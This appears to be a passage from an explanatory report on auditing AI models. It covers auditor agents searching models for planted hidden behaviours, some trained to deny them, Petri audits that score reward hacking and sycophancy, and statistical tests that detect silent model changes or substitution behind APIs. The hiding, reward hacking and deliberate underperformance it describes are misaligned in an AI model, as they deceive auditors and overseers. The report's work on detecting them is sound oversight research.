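| Chat alone | 35.5% | Yes |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% | Yes |
| Chat and mass prefilling | 51.6% | From some providers |
| Chat and mass sampling of user messages | 53.2% | No |
| Chat and mass text completion | 58.0% | No |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | No |

In *text completion*, the target continues raw text without the markers that identify it as an assistant talking to a user. This can reveal things that the model has learned to hide only when it is acting as an assistant. *Sampling user messages* makes the target write the user's side of the conversation, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the target's reply. In the "mass" versions, a second model wrote many varied inputs for the tool, and the agent received all the results at once.

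Sheshadri and colleagues class all three as black-box tools because none requires access to the model's internals. But an outsider who can only send chat messages cannot request raw text completion. Many providers also restrict or forbid prefilling, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. For most commercial chatbots, the relevant figure is therefore closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

The mass versions also mattered more than the tools themselves. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three tools, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Part of the increase from 35.5% to 58.0% therefore came from people noticing this and building a way around it. A more capable agent might not need this help, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow.

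### When tools distract the agent

The Petri summaries made the agent slightly worse overall and changed which faults it found. With them, it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Most of Petri's standard seeds at the time dealt with sabotage, and agents that read the summaries pursued those ideas instead of exploring for themselves. Steering the models towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

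The five white-box tools, which used the model's internal activity, had mixed effects. On the easiest targets to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with stronger training in secrecy, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. They could still make a large difference on individual targets. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model pointed to AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs.

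Outsiders may still lose a lot by not having the weights. AuditBench mainly shows that its agent made poor use of the evidence from its tools. Anthropic's 2025 investigator depended on its extra tools, including a search through training data that was not part of AuditBench. Newer white-box methods may also do better. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a small part of the target on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

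The scoring favoured the agent in two ways. The agent could assume there was a planted behaviour to find, which a real auditor cannot. It also had ten guesses, and anyone asked to list ten likely faults of a chatbot would probably include flattery and deferring to users. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. If the agent used all ten guesses on a real model with one hidden behaviour, at least nine would normally be wrong.

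*Distill to Detect* (2026) used both Petri and the AuditBench agent to look for planted preferences, such as a liking for owls or for Fanta. It told the agents to look for a preference without naming the subject, a hint like the one in Liu and Yang's prompt.

### How the fault got into the model

Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on invented documents that described it and others on sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to reveal it, either by imitating discreet replies or with a second method that also penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and discreet replies, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On the latter models, no tool beat plain chat by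 more than about 2 percentage points.

The same behaviour can therefore be fairly easy or very hard to find, depending on its origin. Nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a commercial model with an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that all four may be too easy to be realistic, because narrow training tends to leave a compact trace in the model, while a natural fault may be more diffuse.

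Planting a fault clumsily can also make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined a published set of models that use a secret rule to decide whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them no longer gave any explanation when asked. An auditor's failure to find the fault in such a model is little evidence of how the auditor would do on models that can still hold a conversation.

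Wang, Bau and Wallace then built 163 medical models with one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only the answers, not the reasoning. An auditor agent saw ten biased answers and could then question the model further. Without white-box tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model cited the patient's race, sex or age when explaining a biased answer. This suggests that an agent limited to queries relied largely on the models' self-reports. A biased model that gives other reasons for its answers would be much harder to catch, at least for an agent that doesn't run paired queries.

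### What the auditor agent knows beforehand

What an auditor agent is told can matter as much as which model it audits. Slater and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours, including *reward hacking*, which here means using improper workarounds on coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. The auditor agent was either GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, and the target was either Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 20 audits for each combination. In some audits, the agent could also read records of the target's performance on an existing benchmark for the same behaviour.

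With that extra material, the average reward-hacking score rose for all four pairs of auditor and target. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the target had not changed. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the agent only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, with no records of the target. The agent had apparently learned what a good test of reward hacking looks like, rather than where the target was weak. When they switched to seed instructions that other researchers had written for the same behaviour, the extra material no longer made a difference.

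Other material lowered the scores. Some agents received a real software project to make their scenarios more convincing. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, this cut the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. Perhaps the project narrowed the range of scenarios the agent came up with, or perhaps the targets behave better when a task looks real. If the second explanation is right, the higher scores exaggerate the problem, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

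The choice of auditor had a large effect. Without any extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when a copy of Grok was. The order of two targets can also change with the material provided. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek was clearly more sycophantic than Grok, at 5.7 against 3.4. With the software project, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who had run only one of these versions would have had no reason to doubt the result.

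Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main audit. Publishing the exact brief and the auditor's model version along with the scores would also help, since a score of 6.1 means little without them.

### An example, a frequency and an absence

Auditor agents are best at finding examples. One transcript in which a chatbot helps a manic user empty a savings account proves that the chatbot can do this, however strange the conversation that led to it. A person can read the transcript, check whether the judge model scored it correctly and send the same messages again to see whether the behaviour recurs. The example is still valid even if a different brief would have produced a different average score.

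Finding a behaviour does not show how often it occurs, because the measured rate depends on the mix of seeds. If 18 of 180 seeds invite the target to flatter the user, and it does so half the time, flattery appears in 5% of the audits. If 90 of the seeds invited flattery, the figure would be 25% for the same model. Anthropic says the scores in its own charts are mainly useful for comparing models, because the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary. Retrying a conversation from an earlier point inflates the figures further, because a target that rarely agrees to a bad plan may still do so in one of 20 attempts.

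To estimate how often a discovered fault occurs, the auditor has to state it as a property and measure it on a random sample from a defined population of queries, as in the election audit. Part of this can be automated. Anthropic's second agent of 2025 wrote tests for named behaviours, and Meridian Labs offers a companion tool, Petri Bloom, that generates scenarios for a single behaviour and runs them reproducibly. But the resulting rate still applies to scenarios that a model invented, not to real users' queries.

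Showing that a model has no hidden fault is harder still. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and uses an agent that finds such behaviours 35.5% of the time and is assumed never to raise a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 14%. With the 96% detection rate from the stroke models, it would fall to about 1%, but that rate applies only to large faults of the three kinds named in the prompt.

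Repeating the search may not help much. In the stroke study, the agent missed the same reversal in all three runs. Some of AuditBench's behaviours appear only in contexts that the agent seldom tried, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that an agent "cannot identify something it never observes". The rule of three doesn't apply either, because an agent's searches are not random draws from what users send. An auditor who finds nothing in 300 searches therefore can't conclude that fewer than 1% of conversations go wrong. Reporting which planted faults the same agent can find with the same brief, and how often, would be more informative.

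## Detecting that the model behind an API has changed

An audit result describes an endpoint on the days when the auditor queried it. If the provider later changes the model, a published error rate may no longer hold, and the API may give no sign of the change. The model can change even while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek kept the API name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Of the nine developers they studied, only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering through the API was the one described in its safety report.

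Auditors therefore need *change detection*, which means deciding from outputs alone whether an endpoint still behaves as it did at an earlier time.

### Comparing two batches of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) states the task as a hypothesis test. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the endpoint gives reply *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) that probability on a later date. The null hypothesis is that *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt in the test set. The auditor sees only sampled replies, so a program collects a batch on each date and measures the distance between the batches.

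A *permutation test* tests whether that distance is larger than chance would produce. The program pools the two batches, then repeatedly splits the replies at random into two new batches and measures the distance between them. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels and the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

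It would be simpler to send one prompt twice and see whether the replies differ, but they often differ when nothing has changed.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Sampling is the most familiar reason that replies to the same prompt differ. A language model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the server picks a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, two replies to the same prompt usually diverge within a few words.

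At temperature zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the reply. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that nearly all endpoints give varying replies mainly because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

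Replies may also vary because successive requests reach different types of chip. A server may also reuse stored work on the beginning of a prompt, which changes how many tokens it processes in one pass, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains. When two tokens have almost the same score, any of these differences can reverse their order, and the model then continues the reply from a different word.

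OpenAI warns programmers about this and has offered a "system fingerprint" field to help them track changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). But the field is not independent evidence, because OpenAI supplies it. An outside auditor needs a test that can detect a lasting shift despite the background variation.

### Model Equality Testing, the earlier baseline

Gao and colleagues' own test compares whole replies. In its standard form, a program asks for continuations of 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each and up to 50 tokens long. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between two batches is then

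(average similarity within the first batch) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If two replies from the same batch match at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different batches match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the distance would be about 0.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77% against models that had a hidden watermark or were *quantized*. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The test had much less power against the mildest quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported lower power for small quantized models, below 20% and usually near the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

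### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use much less text. Their program sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider). It then compares two batches of these replies, for instance ten from last week and ten from today:

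1. List every token that appears in either batch. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest log-probability in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each batch.
3. Compute the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Run a permutation test on that number.

In symbols, the statistic in step 3 is

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

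where *n* is the number of different tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two batches. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 last week and average −0.55, −1.10 and −2.60 today. The differences are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, so *S* is about 0.15. Whether that is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which the permutation test takes into account.

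One letter can be enough because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which slightly changes its response to any prompt. To test this, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The table compares their method with two older ones. The last column gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one.

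| Method | What it uses | Requests per hour | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 1 | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token continuations | 25 | $146 | 0.670 |
| Algebra benchmark | Answers to multiple-choice questions | 100 | $332 | 0.878 |

The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices. The confidence intervals for the AUCs of log-probability tracking and the algebra benchmark overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking over the benchmark is its lower price. But tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra benchmark required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA,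 a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) did. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that detects model changes using only the returned text. A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, for the highest score.

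Prompts that leave the top two tokens tied are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores. The odds of one token against another are exp(gap/*T*), where the gap is the difference between their scores and *T* is the temperature. If an update opens a gap of 0.01 between two tied tokens, the split at a temperature of 1 moves only from 50:50 to about 50.2:49.8, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so one of the tokens almost never appears. If one token was already well ahead, a small change makes no visible difference at low temperature.

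Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but rounding and the background variation described above make them common enough to find by trial and error. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send many random short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Pick five of these and send each one 50 times, to record how often each first token appears.
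3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. For each prompt, compute the *total variation distance* between the old and new shares of first tokens, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Average this over the five prompts.

Taking only three samples per prompt can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a prompt used to produce "Yes" and "The" equally often. If the model has not changed, three new samples will still all give the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. An auditor who raised an alarm whenever one of the two tokens was missing would therefore raise a false alarm in a quarter of checks on one prompt, and at least one false alarm in 76% of checks on five such prompts.

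Averaging over the prompts solves most of this problem. Three matching replies give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17, so the distance for an unchanged model averages 0.25. The average over five prompts reaches 0.5 only if every prompt gives three matching replies in the same check, which happens in about one check in a thousand. After a change that breaks all five ties, the average is about 0.5 at every check, and it approaches 1 if the first tokens are entirely new.

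When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real endpoints, they also required the shift to persist, counting a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This prevents one day's chance result from counting as a change, but the rule is strict, because a change that only breaks ties barely reaches the threshold.

On a similar set of altered models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking is not directly comparable with B3IT's $2.20, because it covers only one request an hour and a complete B3IT check takes 15. Ten log-probability requests an hour, enough for a fresh batch each time, would cost about $1.40 a year. Where border inputs exist, detecting changes without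 log-probabilities therefore costs only slightly more.

Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 1,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. Trying more prompts, and allowing extra tokens for models that reason before answering, raised this to 78%. On two endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so the first token was not visible. Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking works in its standard form on GPT-6 Astra because of the API limits described earlier.

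### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system that can work at any temperature. Stability Monitor sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, each producing a few tokens, and turns every reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it computes the *energy distance* between the old and new embeddings:

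2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

The distance for each prompt is about zero if nothing has changed. The program adds up the distances for all the prompts and runs a permutation test. It repeats this every few hours against the same baseline and combines the evidence using a method that accounts for repeated testing. After an alarm, the latest set of replies becomes the new baseline.

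Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing models on their own server. It detected switches to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and lower precision, each at the next hourly check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. They did not test slight fine-tuning, so the system can't be compared directly with the other two methods on the smallest changes.

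Stability Monitor needs 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT. But an auditor can use the same prompts for every endpoint and keep them after a change, whereas B3IT may need a new search for border inputs. The shared prompts also let the auditor compare providers that offer the same model.

### Changes on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

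These numbers cover only large shifts. To avoid false alarms, the researchers required *S* to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A shift of 1.0 in log-probability multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. This rule would probably miss a single step of fine-tuning, which the method could detect in the laboratory.

In a field test, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to nearly 5. Hourly checks of these cheaper models would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

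One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to its changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B on January 29, 2026. Applications that still requested the old model would have received replies from one with about twice as many parameters. Two other changes, on DeepSeek endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, happened around the time Together AI made a similar switch, so they may have had the same cause.

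Providers have otherwise said little. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several of them about suspected changes found by log-probability tracking. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. But when Stability Monitor raised an alarm in December 2025, Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

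These few confirmations show that an alarm can reflect a real change, but most of the 45 suspected changes are unconfirmed. No one outside the companies knows how many changes the two methods missed.

Stability Monitor also showed that the same model can be steady at one provider and erratic at another. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra led to an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, led to none. Alarms this frequent are hard to explain as a series of updates. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over machines that behaved differently.

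### Is it the advertised model?

Change detection compares an endpoint with its own past, so it cannot catch a provider that has served a cheaper model than advertised from the start. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift within one named model from substitution of another. To detect substitution, an auditor needs a trusted sample from the advertised model.

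For open models, the auditor can produce that sample by running the published weights. Gao and colleagues did this in summer 2024 for 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

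An API can fail this kind of test even when the provider serves the right model, because a different temperature, a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words also changes the replies. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such settings while catching *partial substitution*, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

Their method depends on how surprising each reply is to the advertised model. The *surprisal* of a token is its log-probability without the minus sign, so a token with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and computes, for each reply,

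*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Legitimate serving choices tend to shift *z* for the whole batch, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies with unusually high values. API-TAIL first finds the temperature at which the values of *z* balance out around zero, which removes most of the batch-wide shift. It then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. The endpoint fails if the count is higher than the auditor would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving the model.

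On one set of short replies, up to 7 of 200 could look odd before the endpoint failed. If the provider sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, only about 20 of the 200 replies come from that model, and at least 8 replies must look odd for the test to detect the substitution. Even so, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 simulated cases of 10% substitution. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. After Mei and colleagues adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest variation, it had no power in the same comparison.

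An older release of the same model can be almost undetectable, though. When Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long replies, the statistical power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. The method also fails for Claude or GPT models, because outsiders do not have the weights.

### Fingerprints from obscure facts

For closed models, the auditor can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. It uses questions about facts that are obscure enough for models to disagree about but familiar enough for one model to give the same answer each time. One question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C. The stored answer doesn't have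 to be correct, because a mistake that only one model repeats identifies that model just as well.

The program first has the official model propose hundreds of such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. It can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. It then asks the official model again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.3% of 224 questions. The program takes the upper 99% confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4%, as the highest plausible rate for the genuine model. A reseller's endpoint then fails if about 16 or more of its 224 answers differ from the official model's.

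In tests on 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints, or in 28 more with newer questions and models. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% after 44 tests without one. KBF was worse than API-TAIL at detecting partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate once the reseller sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class.

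Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Seven endpoints failed, six of which offered Claude models. In a larger set of platforms, seven sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed on five of these platforms, and the higher-priced version failed on one. This pattern is consistent with some resellers using a different model to cut costs, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would need further evidence.

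A single check cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the cost of preparing the questions. At $0.67 each, hourly checks would cost nearly $5,900 a year, so KBF suits occasional checks better than continuous monitoring.

KBF is also insensitive to small changes by design. It passed all nine quantized endpoints in one test, so a pass is weak evidence that a model hasn't been slightly altered. KBF does detect larger drift. Ten of 11 official endpoints still matched their stored answers after about six months, but GLM-5's disagreement with its own answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor still using the old answers might have accused an honest reseller, so the reference needs regular retesting as well.

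### What an alarm leaves open

An auditor cannot determine from any of these tests what a provider did, because a new chip, a bug fix and a retrained model can all trigger the same alarm. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

The size of a detected change is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on coding problems, their distance measure accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed. A change in the serving software can matter even if the weights stay the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. To find out whether a change has affected an audit's conclusion, the auditor has to repeat the original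 measurement, such as the refusal rate on medical questions. Finding the cause requires human investigation and usually the provider's help.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm, because a serious fault may affect only some requests. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some requests went to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a monitor had been averaging log-probabilities and the faulty replies differed from normal ones by 2.0, the average would have moved by only 0.32, well below the threshold of 1.0 in the field study.

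A fault may also affect only some subjects. If a provider sends only medical questions to a cheaper model, or adds a faulty filter for questions about voting, the reply to the prompt "x" stays the same. A monitor that asks the right kind of question can still miss a rare failure. If an update makes one answer in 1,000 dangerously wrong, a batch of 250 answers has only a 22% chance of containing at least one of them, and one odd answer would barely change the average distance.

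Monitoring an API can also miss changes to the chatbot that most people use. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, and such a change need not affect the API. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

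## How often an audit can be repeated and how soon it notices a fault

DeepSeek put ten releases behind one API name in nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. An auditor who tested that endpoint once a year, the interval New York City sets for hiring tools, would publish an error rate for a model that DeepSeek would replace several times before the next test. Testing more often keeps results current, but it requires more queries and produces more false alarms.

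### Periodic, continuous and real-time auditing

A *periodic* audit repeats a measurement on set dates or after each release. The first report from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, for example, covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 developers for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

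Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, use "continuous auditing" to mean automatic checks at regular intervals, an idea they take from finance. In practice, this means periodic audits that start automatically and have short gaps between them. They describe most AI audits as manual and one-off. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, distinguish continuous auditing from continuous monitoring, which a company's managers use to check their own controls.

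*Real-time* auditing checks every decision as the system makes it, ideally before the decision affects anyone. An outsider with API access can't do this for decisions about other people. Suppose a bank's credit model rejects 3,000 applicants today, one of them because the bank's software entered her income as zero. The auditor can test the model with invented applicants but never sees the 3,000 real applications. The tests may not reveal the error, because the model's answer to an income of zero may be correct.

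Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe a system that extracts key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency. The records they collect from it include version numbers, time stamps, whether each run finished, the system's confidence, and which facts users corrected. The corrections are especially useful because they give an auditor correct answers that nobody had to prepare for the audit. Their other case is a platform for health data, where an auditor may ask whether the software checked patients' consent before an analysis. The auditor couldn't tell from the result of the analysis, which would look the same either way.

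Logs help only if they record the right things. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 machine-learning projects whose code or discussions dealt with issues such as privacy and fairness. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for these purposes, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness, and the developers did not log fairness measures. Projects that ignore these issues probably log even less.

Live traffic also provides far more cases. If a fault affects 0.8% of a million daily requests, the provider's logs contain 8,000 affected requests a day. An outsider who sends 50 queries a day would encounter an affected request about every two and a half days.

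### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an AI agent completes 80% of an auditor's tasks, and an update lowers this to 75%. A test with 80% power needs about 1,090 tasks from before the update and 1,090 from after it, by the sample-size formula given earlier. At 50 tasks a day, the auditor needs 22 days after the update to collect the second set.

The wait can be longer if the auditor compares fixed 22-day blocks. If the fall comes halfway through a block, that block averages 77.5%, and the test has about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The alarm will more likely come at the end of the next block, 33 days after the fall.

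An auditor with enough earlier results to make the 80% practically certain needs only about 530 new tasks, which take 11 days. Bigger faults also show up sooner. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 tasks on each side, or less than two days.

An auditor may never see a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 queries is only about 39%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 300 queries, or six days at 50 queries a day. The auditor may also see the fault without recognising it. If the agent normally fails one task in five, one more failure will not attract attention.

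Some faults also end before an auditor checks for them. If a server malfunctions for three hours, an auditor who sends all 50 queries at one random moment of the day has a one-in-eight chance of sending them during the fault. If the auditor spread the queries evenly over the day, about six would fall within those three hours.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A program that tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, an endpoint that never changes will still produce about 88 false alarms a year. An auditor watching 20 such endpoints would get nearly five a day and would probably soon stop investigating them.

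The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, the auditor can divide 0.05 by 8,760, the number of tests, and use the result, about 0.0000057, as the false-alarm rate for each test. Detecting a given difference at that level takes about 3.7 times as many queries per test as at the usual 5%. A permutation test would also need more than 175,000 shuffles each time, because the smallest p-value it can return is about one divided by the number of shuffles. The auditor also has to decide the number of tests in advance.

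Adding each day's results to a growing sample and rerunning an ordinary test every evening doesn't avoid the problem. In Li's study of judge models, a test repeated this way usually raised a false alarm.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

With a *betting test*, the auditor can start without choosing the number of checks in advance. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain the test with an imaginary gambler who suspects that a model is unfair and bets on the audit's results before they arrive.

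Take a hiring tool that may favour men. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor sees the tool's decisions on one man and one woman drawn at random, counting selection as 1 and rejection as 0. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

1 + *λ* × (man's result − woman's result)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the round's results. With *λ* = 0.4, wealth grows by 40% if the tool selects only the man, shrinks by 40% if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.

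If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the game is fair. A gambler who plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. More generally, *Ville's inequality* states that

*P*(wealth ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

The auditor can check the wealth after every round, for years if necessary, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

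If the tool instead selects 50% of men and 30% of women, it selects only the man in 35% of rounds and only the woman in 15%. Wealth then typically grows by about 4% a round and reaches 20 after about 73 rounds. A real auditor doesn't know that 0.4 is the best bet for these rates and has to learn it from earlier rounds, so reaching 20 takes longer.

Statisticians call the multiplier in each round an *e-value*, which is a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. The running product is also an e-value, and a larger product is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. In Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues apply e-value methods to the p-values from successive checks. Weak evidence can add up this way, but slowly. Detecting the small temperature change took 18 checks and a total of 14,400 requests.

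The 5% limit applies to one endpoint and one baseline. An auditor who runs a separate betting test on each of 20 stable endpoints should expect at most one false alarm in total, however long the tests run. The hourly tests at the 1% level would produce about 1,750 false alarms on the same endpoints in the first year.

### Betting on fairness

Chugg and colleagues set the bet with a rule that starts at zero and adjusts after every round. They prove that the test will eventually detect any constant gap. The expected number of rounds is at most proportional to

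(1/*Δ*²) × log(1/(*Δ*²*α*))

where *Δ* is the gap between the two groups' average results. Halving the gap therefore slightly more than quadruples this limit.

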